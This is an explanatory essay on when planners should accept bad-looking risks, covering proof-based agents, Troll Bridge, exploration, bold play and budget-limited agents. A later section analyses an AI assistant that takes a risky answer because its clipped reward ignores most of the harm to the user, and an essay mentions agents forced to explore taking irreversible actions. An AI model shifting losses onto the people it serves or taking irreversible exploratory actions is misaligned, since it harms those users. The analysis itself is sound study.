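# When a planner with no well-supported option should accept a bad-looking risk, and how to set the limit

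## When a planner has no justified option left

A planner is anything that chooses actions by predicting their likely results, such as a person organising a rescue, a firm scheduling deliveries or a program steering a robot. Theories of planning mostly concern the choice among options that have something in their favour, but sometimes a planner has no such option. It cannot prove that any available action will work, or no action is likely to work, or every action looks worse on average than doing nothing. An action looks bad when the planner's current estimates rate it as unlikely to succeed or as worse on average than declining it. Taking such an action can still be right, but it can also be a mistake, and the planner has to judge which before it sees the outcome. The question of when to take such an action has no single founding text, and decision theory, automated planning and the study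 of search each deal with part of it.

Planners can also get stuck in other ways, which are called impasses in Soar, a software architecture for building general-purpose agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) lists three causes: the agent's knowledge suggests no action, the agent doesn't know enough to choose among several actions, or it has chosen one and doesn't know how to carry it out. Soar then sets up a subproblem to resolve the impasse and, according to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), can compile the solution into a rule for next time. A well-known example of an impasse is the parable, linked with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, of an ass that starved between two equally distant piles of hay because it could not choose. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld named their planning program BURIDAN after the philosopher in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic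 Planning* (1994).

A planner with no justified option has actions it could take, and knows how to take them, but none passes its test for acting. This differs from the case of Buridan's ass, which had two good options. Whether any of the planner's actions passes depends a great deal on the test.

### A rover with one attempt

Suppose a stranded rover can either stop or make one attempt to reach a goal worth 100 points. Taking a slow route subtracts 5 points and succeeds with probability 0.08. Climbing a slope subtracts 10 points whatever the outcome. If the slope is firm, the rover reaches the goal. If it is soft, the rover fails but is unharmed. If it is icy, the rover is lost, which subtracts another 150 points.

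| Action | What happens | Probability | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | Rover arrives | 0.08 | +95 |
| Slow route | Rover does not arrive | 0.92 | −5 |
| Slope | Firm: rover arrives | 0.3 | +90 |
| Slope | Soft: harmless failure | 0.5 | −10 |
| Slope | Icy: rover lost | 0.2 | −160 |
| Stop | Nothing | 1 | 0 |

Stopping is the rover's fallback, the option it takes if the planner declines the risky action. In other settings, the fallback might be to wait or ask a human for help, and its value need not be zero.

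The expected value of an action is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- Slow route: 0.08 × 100 − 5 = 3
- Slope: 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 − 10 = −10

On the slow route, the rover loses 5 points about 92 times in 100 and gains 95 the rest of the time. No single attempt yields 3 points, which is the average the rover would get over many attempts.

A planner often has to choose a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation, rather than a single action. For the rover with one attempt, the policy is just one action. If the rover could test the ground first, its policy could be "test the slope, climb if it is firm, otherwise stop", and the value of that policy can differ from the value of simply climbing.

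### Acting only on proof

The strictest planner acts only when it has a proof, which in automated planning usually means a proof of success. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) distinguishes a "strong" plan, which reaches the goal on every possible course of events, from a "weak" one, which reaches it on some. A robot may have no strong plan for a task if objects keep slipping from its hand. Weak plans can rest on wildly optimistic assumptions about what will happen. The rover has no strong plan, and both of its routes are weak plans, but a route with a one-in-a-million chance of success would be a weak plan too.

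In *SAP Speaks PDDL*, Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (2014) measured how often a demand for guarantees leaves a planner without a plan. They used a model of business processes that the software company SAP had built for other purposes. The goal of a typical task was to have a customer quote archived and a follow-up document created. Along the way, the system checks whether the quote is complete. If it isn't, the process has hit a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached, and repeating the check gives the same answer. Their planner found a guaranteed plan for 10.38% of the 548,987 test tasks.

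The planner's failures were mostly due to the tasks rather than the search program. In a second run, set up so that the planner could prove a task unsolvable, it proved that 74.1% of the tasks have no guaranteed plan. Hoffmann and his co-authors then accepted a weaker kind of plan, which could contain failing branches as long as at least one outcome of each uncertain step led on to the goal and every branch marked as failed really was hopeless. With this change, the planner solved 80.48% of the tasks, and the share for goals with a single condition rose from 58.85% to 100%. The researchers advised looking for a guaranteed plan first, for a second or less, and then switching to the weaker kind.

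These percentages depend on the goals the researchers generated, which are not a sample of what SAP's customers ask for. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this for the guaranteed plans. The weaker plans also don't include probabilities, so a step that works one time in a thousand counts the same as one that nearly always works. Still, on the same tasks, a planner that required a guaranteed plan would have been stuck about nine times in ten, while one that accepted a plan that might succeed would have been stuck about two times in ten.

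A planner can also judge each policy by searching for a formal proof of how much utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is) would follow from selecting it, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes. The agent needs a fallback if the search finds nothing useful, and in an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) the programmer supplies a default action. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the machine must prove a statement about expected value (an average weighted by probability) before it switches to a new program, and that it can follow an ordinary value-maximising policy while it searches for the proof.

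Under this version of the proof standard, the rover has a justified option, because simple arithmetic on the numbers in the table proves that the slow route has the highest expected value of the three actions. But the proof assumes the 0.08 estimate is correct. If the estimate is wrong, the proof is still valid but the advice may be worthless. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raises the same objection to proofs about goals in the outside world, because they rest on assumed probabilities.

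A proof may also exist and be out of reach. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts, and almost nobody could give it in time. Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, studied what an agent should do when the clock runs out on a proof. They ran a theorem prover on 750 randomly generated logic problems. In 30% of them the claim at issue was true, so an agent starts with a probability of 0.3. When a claim was false, the prover got through 40% of its search without finding a counterexample only a fifth of the time. An agent that has come that far and found none can therefore revise its belief:

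0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.68

The agent has proved nothing, but it can use the probability of 0.68 to compare the expected values of its actions and choose one. An agent that insisted on finishing the proof would have no justified action at the deadline.

### Acting when success is likely enough

BURIDAN uses a looser standard. The user sets a certainty threshold, the lowest probability of success at which the planner will act, and the program looks for a plan that meets it. In an example from Kushmerick and colleagues, a robot must pick up a block, and its gripper starts out dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper picks up the block 95% of the time and a wet one 50% of the time, so simply trying succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. The user's threshold is 0.9, so BURIDAN adds a drying step that works 80% of the time. This raises the chance of a dry gripper to 0.94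 and the chance of success to 0.923, and BURIDAN stops because the plan now meets the threshold. If it had run out of ways to improve the plan before reaching 0.9, it would have reported failure, even though it had a plan that succeeds about four times in five.

With a certainty threshold of 0.5, the rover's planner rejects both routes. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, the planner accepts the slope but still rejects the slow route, so it sends the rover up the slope, which loses 10 points on average and destroys the rover one time in five. No certainty threshold can select only the slow route, because any value low enough to accept it also accepts the slope.

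The missing information is what an attempt costs and how badly it can go wrong, and planners often add a separate limit for each. A cost limit is the most a planner may spend on an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A risk limit is the highest permitted probability of a specified serious loss. Either a cost limit of 8 or a risk limit of 0.1 on losing the rover rules out the slope and leaves the slow route. But a cost limit would still allow a low-cost climb on the same ice, because the 150 points are not part of what the rover spends. A risk limit, in turn, would not prevent the planner from wasting effort on attempts that fail harmlessly.

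In *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, Goldman and Boddy (2013) grant that maximising expected utility is the ideal, but they defend using a threshold on practical grounds. They require a plan to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, for a small ε chosen by the user. Nobody had a way to convert the goals that planning programs use into utilities without human help, and engineers of risky systems already work with failure bounds where they find it infeasible or undesirable to specify a utility for every outcome. A threshold also lets the program skip unlikely branches of its search. These are good reasons, so long as whoever picks the threshold has considered how valuable success is and how bad failure would be.

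### Acting when the average beats the fallback

Under the expected-value standard, a planner may take any action with a higher expected value than the fallback, and if several qualify, it takes the one with the highest. The rover therefore takes the slow route, which has an expected value of 3, compared with 0 for the fallback. The standard allows this without any special exception, even though the slow route fails 92% of the time.

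Haddawy and Hanks worked out exactly when this standard agrees with maximising the chance of success. In Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, the expected utility of a plan is a sum over every way its execution might play out:

EU(plan) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome, given the plan)

Suppose every success is worth the same high amount H and every failure the same low amount L. If p is the probability of success, the sum reduces to L + p(H − L), which rises with p, so the plan most likely to succeed is also the best one. Haddawy and Hanks show that this is guaranteed only when utilities take just two values in this way. The rover's outcomes take five different values across its two routes, and the two rankings differ. The slope has a better chance of arriving, 0.3 against 0.08, but a worse average. A goal stated as plain success or failure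 also can't represent being slightly late, bringing back two books out of three, or saving fuel. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s, and 55 of them defined success this way.

The expected-value standard can also leave a planner stuck. If every risky action averages less than the fallback, as would happen to the rover if the slow route were closed, the planner can justify stopping but nothing that gets it nearer the goal. It is worse off if it cannot work out the averages. Thorstad and Mogensen, in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, consider the view that most of an option's expected value usually lies in its effects on the distant future. People have no idea whether getting up early will make that future better or worse, so on this view they may be unable to justify even that, and "decision paralysis threatens". Someone with a train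 to catch and a certainty threshold of 0.9 could justify getting up early, because it will very probably get them to the station.

### Why an action looks bad

Suppose an engineer wants the rover to climb the slope anyway. Whether she can justify the climb depends on why the slope looks bad, and there are four possible reasons.

The estimate may be untested. Perhaps the figures for firm, soft and icy ground came from one blurred photograph. If the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the slope would be worth 25 points on average and would easily beat the slow route. But they might just as well be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which would make it worth −35. An unreliable estimate is not enough reason to take the slope. She also needs some reason to think that the estimate is too pessimistic, or that trying the slope is a sensible way to check it.

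Points may be the wrong measure, because what matters is reaching a goal or avoiding ruin, a loss that ends the planner's ability to act. If the rover will freeze tonight unless it reaches the goal, losing it on the ice is no worse than failing to arrive. Only the chance of arriving counts, and the slope's 0.3 beats 0.08 even though every estimate of the ground is unchanged. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, observe that dividing resources to maximise humanity's chance of surviving a set of risks has a different structure from many decision problems. The engineer would have to argue from what the mission is for and show that the deadline is real.

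The attempt may instead be valuable as exploration, which means taking an action partly to learn what it does. The operators of a second rover might learn from a failed climb which ground to avoid. That lesson would have to be worth more than 13 points for the slope to score higher than the slow route, and it is worth nothing unless it could change a later decision.

Otherwise the slope is as bad a risk as it looks. The engineer has sound estimates, nothing depends on acting tonight, no second rover is coming, and the climb loses 10 points on average. Trying it would be a poor decision even if the ground turned out to be firm.

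A doubtful estimate, an all-or-nothing goal and a useful lesson each require different evidence, and none of them is an argument for taking risks in general. The engineer also cannot use evidence for one to support another. For example, a blurred photograph is not evidence that the rover will freeze, nor is a real deadline evidence that the slope is icier than it looks.

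## Why an agent that acts only on proof still has to try things

A doubtful estimate of the rover's slope improves only if somebody tests it. Proofs don't depend on experience, but an agent that acts only on proof also has to be prepared to take actions it has no good reason to take, because of the way logic treats actions that never happen.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes a precise model of such an agent and credits it to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent is a program, and so is the world it lives in. It works in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and searches for proofs of statements of this form:

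If I take action a, my payoff is u.

Once the agent has proved a payoff for each action, it takes the action with the highest payoff. Suppose it can pick up either a $5 note or a $10 note. It can prove from the world's code that taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10, so it takes the ten.

If some action has no proved payoff, Slepnev's agent gives up. An agent with a default action, like the one in *Embedded Agency*, takes the default instead, even though it has proved nothing good about that default. For example, an agent that stays put by default will stay in a burning building if it can't prove what happens when it leaves.

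Another problem is that some proofs are too easy to find. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A never happens, the statement is true whether or not B is true. So if the agent can prove that it won't take the ten, it can also prove that taking the ten pays 10, or nothing, or a million dollars. Benson-Tilsen calls this the problem of spurious counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent did something it doesn't do.

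These empty claims can cost the agent money. Suppose it stops at the first payoff it proves for each action, and it first proves that taking the ten pays 0. It then takes the five. Since it never takes the ten, the claim is true, and the agent has made no logical error.

An agent can reach such a claim through Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "if I take the ten, I get 0". An agent whose search would reach a proof of P first would then take the five, which makes P true. The agent can work this out from its own code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

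### Two kinds of exploration step

Slepnev's remedy appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Decision theorists call this the chicken rule. If the agent's logic is sound, the rule is never triggered, because any proof that triggered it would have a false conclusion. But the rule prevents the agent from proving that it won't take the ten, and so from deriving empty claims about what would happen if it did.

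Some proof-based agents get the same protection without a separate rule. *Musings on Exploration*, an online essay on decision theory, calls this an implicit exploration step. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it could also prove that the ten pays a million, and it would take the ten.

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs need an exploration step that really happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, present an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves those probabilities over time. They call such an algorithm a logical inductor. It can learn patterns among mathematical truths long before it has the computing power to check them. An agent built on a logical inductor can estimate the payoff of an action by looking only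 at the cases in which it takes that action:

P(payoff, given action) = P(payoff and action) / P(action)

The formula divides by the probability that the agent takes the action, so it is undefined if the agent is certain it won't act and unreliable if the agent is nearly certain. An error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the answer by 0.002 when the action has probability 0.5, but by 0.1 when the action has probability 0.01. Logical-inductor agents therefore have an explicit rule that they take an action whenever they are sufficiently certain they won't take it.

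Without some rule of this kind, an agent that always takes the best-looking action may never correct an estimate that is too low, because it never tries the action it underestimates. Suppose a delivery robot can use a bridge worth 10 points a day or a ford worth 3, and its initial estimate for the bridge is 1. It will use the ford every day and never learn that the bridge is better. If its initial estimate for the bridge had been 12, it would have begun to correct the mistake after one crossing.

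*Musings on Exploration* cites an extreme case from work by Leike and Hutter. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable world it might be in. If it starts out believing that any departure from one fixed list of actions very probably leads to hell, it will follow that list forever.

The drawback of forced exploration is that some actions can't be undone. One of the essay's examples is launching a nuclear arsenal. Its author expects that an agent able to rewrite itself would delete the exploration step. One commenter argued that the agent would keep the step if it recognised that it needed exploration to reason about alternatives. Another suggested that an agent could learn mostly from the exploration of simpler agents like itself, so that few agents would ever cause a disaster by exploring. The author replied that the usual design still makes each agent explore infinitely often.

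### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem caused by the exploration step itself. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the version for proof-based agents, the bad reason is that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent, meaning it proves a contradiction.

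| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and its logic is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent stays where it is | 0 |

Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent could cross and collect its 10 points. It does not cross because of the following argument, where P is the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

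1. Suppose the agent can prove P, and suppose it crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved some payoff for crossing that is at least as good as staying, so it must also have proved that crossing pays +10 or 0.
3. It has now proved two different payoffs for a crossing that really takes place, so its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
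5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, and Löb's theorem then gives it a proof of P.

The agent can also prove that staying yields 0, so it stays. P is then true, but only because the agent never crosses. The agent concluded that only an agent with broken logic would cross after proving that crossing was bad, and it reached this conclusion without looking at the bridge.

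Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, not to the refusal itself. A consistent system like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that needs proof cannot establish that the bridge is safe. Its certainty of an explosion matters more once it is allowed to take risks. If it gives its logic a 1% chance of being inconsistent, the expected value of crossing should be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far better than staying.

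In Demski's probabilistic version, however, the agent still refuses. It takes the action with the highest expected value, except that it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only when this exception is what makes the agent cross. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10. Its expected value for crossing is then below 0, so only the exception could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, this reasoning makes the agent certain that crossing would set off the explosion. Demski points out that the agent would refuse even if the explosion lost it only 0.000001 points, because it treats the explosion as certain instead of weighing it as a risk.

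Random exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also punishes exploration. An agent that had proved crossing to be bad would cross only while exploring or because its logic was inconsistent. The troll would punish it in either case, so the same argument still holds. Demski claims that a logical-inductor agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop. *Troll Bridge* leaves out the details of that case, which turned out to matter.

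### How the agent might get across

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's refusal to cross was sane, because it would cross only if it had proved something that a consistent agent can't prove. Demski answers with an analogy to chess. A player considering a queen sacrifice should work out what follows on the board, rather than reason that only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the next few moves, so the sacrifice must fail. That reasoning is circular, since the move looks foolish only because the player has already rejected it.

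*Musings on Exploration* raises a different objection, that the test is unfair because a troll could defeat most learning methods by punishing whatever they use to explore. Agents learn what their actions cause by experimenting, so nobody should expect them to do well in a world that punishes experiments. This is a fair point about a learner that does no logical reasoning. But Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, replies that such a learner can still get across if it starts out optimistic, because it crosses for the reward and the troll leaves it alone. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, even though it would be safe if it crossed.

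Another way to block the argument is to loosen the connection between proof and belief. *passing troll bridge* does this with a modified logical inductor. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on statements, and the prices serve as the agent's probabilities. In the standard design, if a proof that crossing fails appeared, a trader could bet an enormous amount on that statement without risk. The price would jump, the agent would not cross, and step 5 of the argument would hold. The modified design limits how much a trader can bet at once.

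The payoffs in this version are 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. One trader with a large budget buys bets on a safe crossing whenever their price drops below 51 cents, which keeps the estimated value of crossing just above that of staying. The agent would cross even if it saw a proof that it shouldn't, so the argument against crossing fails and no such proof appears.

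*Passing troll bridge* calls its own method "horribly hacky". The method relies on a conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, which the author expected to be true but had not proved. It also relies on news of safe crossings arriving as promptly as news of explosions. Demski objects that tying belief closely to proof is an improvement everywhere else, and that the only reason for loosening that tie here is that the agent gets a better result.

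Demski would rather change how the agent estimates the result of an action it hasn't taken. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, these estimates must agree with the agent's ordinary conditional probabilities in real situations, because otherwise somebody could offer it a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. They can differ inside a hypothetical. If we suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it can still estimate that crossing would yield +10, and cross. Since its logic is consistent, the bridge holds, and step 5 fails. With no proof that crossing is bad, the two kinds of estimate can agree that it is good.

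This would solve the problem without loosening the agent's logic, but Demski had not yet constructed a theory that produces such estimates. The proposal also drops forced exploration, because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroyed the world if it had one. Instead, the agent would explore only when it expected to learn enough to justify the risk.

### Testing a promise before rejecting it

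*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids much of this difficulty by judging an agent only on the actions it takes. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1. It has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. In each round, the agent makes its own choice and states the reward it expects.

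The theory places two requirements on the agent. Its expectations must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. It must also test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than it expects, and a test means doing what the hypothesis recommends. The agent keeps a running total for the tests:

total = sum of (reward received − reward promised)

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis forever only if this total falls without limit. The agent does not need to test a hypothesis that predicts a worse outcome than it already expects, so this requirement is much narrower than a rule that the agent must try everything.

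Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the requirements with bets on distant binary digits of π, which seem impossible to predict without calculating them. In each round, the agent can accept a known amount or take a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis recommends accepting the known amount and promises exactly that amount. That promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the digits behave like coin flips, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis passes its tests too. The agent must therefore come to expect at least the higher of 0.5 and the known amount. Since it can't keep expecting more than it gets, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the bet when the known amount is below 0.5 and refuse it when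 the known amount is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

An auction is enough to produce this behaviour. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that breaks its promises runs out of money, but every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one example from the paper, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/n in round n. Suppose it has just run out of money in round 100, its promises are always false, and a reliable rival always bids 0.5. It will have saved enough to win again at about round 165, then at about rounds 272 and 448. The agent never stops testing it, but the tests become so rare that the average reward lost to them falls towards zero.

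The same approach handles a problem that resembles Troll Bridge. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that can take a guaranteed 0.5 or an option that pays 1 only if the agent's own program chooses the guaranteed 0.5. This would be a problem for an agent that knew every logical truth, because whichever choice it foresaw, the other would pay more. The tested agent gets 0 every time it takes the second option, and it settles on the guaranteed 0.5 without ever having to decide what the second option would have paid.

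Their results also imply that such an agent would learn to cross Demski's original bridge if it faced the bridge repeatedly, with the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that recommends crossing and predicts the top reward will be right every time, provided that arithmetic is consistent. The agent can reject that hypothesis only because of failed crossings, not because of a proof that crossing is bad. If a troll blew up the bridge during every test, the agent would still stay away, but because it had observed the explosions.

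The guarantee covers long-run averages. If each round has an option sure to give at least a certain amount of reward, and the agent can identify that option and amount with modest computation, its average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average of those amounts. A similar result holds for options whose rewards are unpredictable but have a known average. Neither result limits how badly the agent does early on, even over its first million rounds.

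The agent must also be able to survive its failed tests. In the theory, the worst result of a test is a reward of 0 in that round, and another decision always follows. The agent tries to maximise only its current reward, although its choices may affect which options it gets later. If a test damaged the agent so badly that every later option had a reward of 0, the agent would still satisfy the guarantee, which compares its rewards only with the options it has in each round. *Musings on Exploration* finds the same gap in logical-inductor decision theory, which scores each round separately and so cannot represent a lasting loss.

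The long-run guarantee in these results is compatible with any finite number of choices, good or bad. The stranded rover has only one attempt, so the results don't determine whether it should climb the slope.

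## When a losing gamble is the best way to reach a goal or avoid ruin

The average return of a gamble may not matter to a planner with only one attempt. Suppose a man has $20 and owes $40 tonight to a lender who will kill him if he doesn't pay. Having $39 is no better for him than having nothing, and having $50 is no better than having $40. He should choose whatever gives him the best chance of reaching $40, even if it loses money on average. As in Haddawy and Hanks's two-value case, this choice also maximizes his expected utility, because all that matters to him is whether he lives or dies.

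### Bold play

The man's only option is a roulette wheel with 38 pockets, 18 of them red. A bet on red wins an amount equal to the stake with probability 18/38, or about 0.474, and otherwise loses the stake. He therefore loses an average of about 5.3 cents per dollar bet.

If he bets all $20 on one spin, he succeeds with probability 0.474. If he bets $1 at a time until he has either $40 or nothing, his chance is much lower:

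1 / (1 + (20/18)^20) ≈ 0.108

Small bets do worse because he has to make so many of them, and the house has an advantage on each one. He finishes with either $40 or nothing, so his average final sum is 40 times his chance of success. That average also equals his original $20 minus his average loss:

40 × P(success) = 20 − 0.053 × (average total amount bet)

With the single spin, he bets $20 and loses $1.05 on average. Betting a dollar at a time takes about 298 spins on average, so he bets about $298 in total and loses $15.66. The single bet gives him a better chance of surviving and costs him less. Not playing would cost him nothing, but he would certainly die.

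In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the chance of winning each even-money bet in such games is below one-half, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. Bold play means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The table compares the two ways of playing for a target of $40.

| Starting money | Chance with bold play | Chance with $1 bets |
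|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.224 | 0.028 |
| $20 | 0.474 | 0.108 |
| $30 | 0.723 | 0.339 |

Chen reports in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation* that Dubins and Savage's result also covers bets at other odds, as long as the game is fair or unfavourable. A betting limit can change the best strategy, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. With a target of $40, betting as boldly as the limit allows is still best if the limit is $10, but not necessarily if it is $12.

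In a favourable game, the gambler should do the opposite. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, proved that betting the minimum each time is optimal if the chance of winning never falls below one-half. With a 20/38 chance of winning each spin, $1 bets would turn $20 into $40 with probability 0.892, compared with 0.526 for a single $20 bet. At this wheel, the man should make small bets if the lender gives him time, even though he is just as desperate.

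A losing gamble can make sense even when the goal isn't a matter of life and death. Suppose the gambler values every dollar equally but also gets a bonus for reaching $40, such as keeping his shop. Walking away leaves him with $20, while the single bet is worth 0.474 × (40 + bonus), so the bet is better once the bonus exceeds about $2.22. With $1 bets, the bonus would have to exceed about $144. A gambler who merely dislikes being behind gets no bonus for catching up, so he should walk away.

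### The energy-budget rule

Foraging theory, the study of how animals should search for food, contains a similar result. Suppose a small bird must collect 10 units of food before dark to survive the night. It can visit a steady source, which provides 8 units on average with a standard deviation of 1, or a variable source, which provides 7 on average with a standard deviation of 4. (The standard deviation measures how widely the amounts vary.) If both follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, the chances of getting enough are:

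- Steady source: 10 is 2 standard deviations above the average, so the chance is about 0.023.
- Variable source: 10 is 0.75 standard deviations above the average, so the chance is about 0.227.

The bird is about ten times as likely to survive if it picks the source with the lower average. If it needed only 6 units, the steady source would be better, giving it a 0.977 chance of survival against 0.599 from the variable source. More generally, the energy-budget rule is that an animal should prefer variable food when its average intake would leave it short, and steady food when the average is more than enough. The rule is exact when the two sources have the same average. Here the steady source has a slightly higher average, so the bird should choose the variable source only when it needs more than about 8.3 units.

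In some experiments, small birds switched to the variable source when they were short of food, but many studies of other animals found no such switch. The rule is a calculation of what would best keep an animal alive, and animals may not follow it.

The calculation also depends on how well the bird, or any other planner, knows the spread of the results. If the variable source had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 4, it would offer no advantage. A planner that has seen only a few results may have a fair idea of the average but a poor idea of how often unusually good results occur, which is what this argument depends on.

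### An agent with a budget that can run out

The bird's calculation covers one night, but if it survives it has to feed again the next day. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse an agent that has to stay in business over many rounds. Each action leads to a reward R, which may be negative, and the reward changes the agent's budget b:

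new budget = b + max(−b, R)

When the agent's budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing more. It can't lose more than its budget in any round, so it plans with a clipped reward of max(−b, R), where b is its current budget and R is the unclipped reward. For example, if its budget is 10 and its action causes a loss of 100, it counts a loss of 10.

The agent tries to maximise its total clipped reward over the remaining rounds. The value of having budget b is therefore:

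value of b = average clipped reward this round + average value of the budget left afterwards

The first term encourages risk, because clipping leaves out part of any large loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability. Shareholders similarly can't lose more than they invested. The second term encourages caution, because an agent that runs out of budget gets no future rewards.

In the main example, an AI assistant is helping a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

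| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average clipped reward at budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (probability 0.9) or −20 (0.1) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (probability 0.95) or −100 (0.05) | 4.5 | 9 |

If the budget is 10 and one round remains, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer. It counts the 5% chance of losing 100 as a 5% chance of losing 10, so the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It would switch to the moderate answer only if its budget were above 50.

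The number of rounds left matters too. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small enough budget takes the risky action when its task is nearly over. An agent with a small budget and many rounds ahead tends to choose the action most likely to keep it going, even if another has a higher average reward. In the example, it asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction one point at a time. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. A budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always enough.

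Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a related game. The player starts with $1 and chooses a coin each round. A silver coin always pays $1, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it averages zero per flip. The game ends if the player runs out of money. Over three rounds, starting with gold yields an average final balance of $6.88 if the player then makes the best choices, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Three models built for step-by-step reasoning, including OpenAI's o3, chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, but silver when told to think as little as possible. The other two models, which lack such reasoning, also chose silver. In a ten-round game, all five chose silver.

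This was an informal test of models from 2025. The goal in the prompt was the highest expected return, which the golden coin gave in the three-round game. The results suggest that a model has to reason for a while to work out that limited liability favours the gamble. They don't show whether it would make the same choice if somebody else had to pay the remaining $9.

### Who pays the rest of the loss

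The extremely detailed answer is the better choice by the assistant's calculation only because that calculation leaves out some of the harm. If the answer goes badly wrong, the person loses 100 points, but the assistant counts only 10. For the person, the moderate answer is worth 7 points on average and the extremely detailed one 4.5, so the assistant's choice leaves them 2.5 points worse off.

A planner that claims to have nothing to lose may be making the same mistake. If the man at the roulette wheel had borrowed his $20 from a friend, the friend would bear any loss. The bet might still be justified to save his life, but he would have to count his friend's money as a cost.

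A larger penalty won't deter the assistant. If the penalty for a terrible answer were 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would still count a loss of 10 and the average would still be 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer of the rewards can instead make a safe action more attractive, if it never has the same outcome as the risky one. Only asking for more detail leaves the person feeling neutral, so if the designer raises the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9, the assistant will ask.

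This fix prevents the disaster, but the person gets an action worth 1 instead of the moderate answer, which was worth 7. Raising the reward for satisfaction wouldn't help, because the extremely detailed answer satisfies people even more often than the moderate one. If no safe action has outcomes of its own, Jarne Ornia and colleagues can't guarantee that any change to the rewards will work.

The other suggestion is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more future reward to lose. In the example, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer once its horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But an assistant with a low budget and a long horizon may ask too many questions, because it puts so much weight on keeping the conversation going.

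### Giving an AI something to lose

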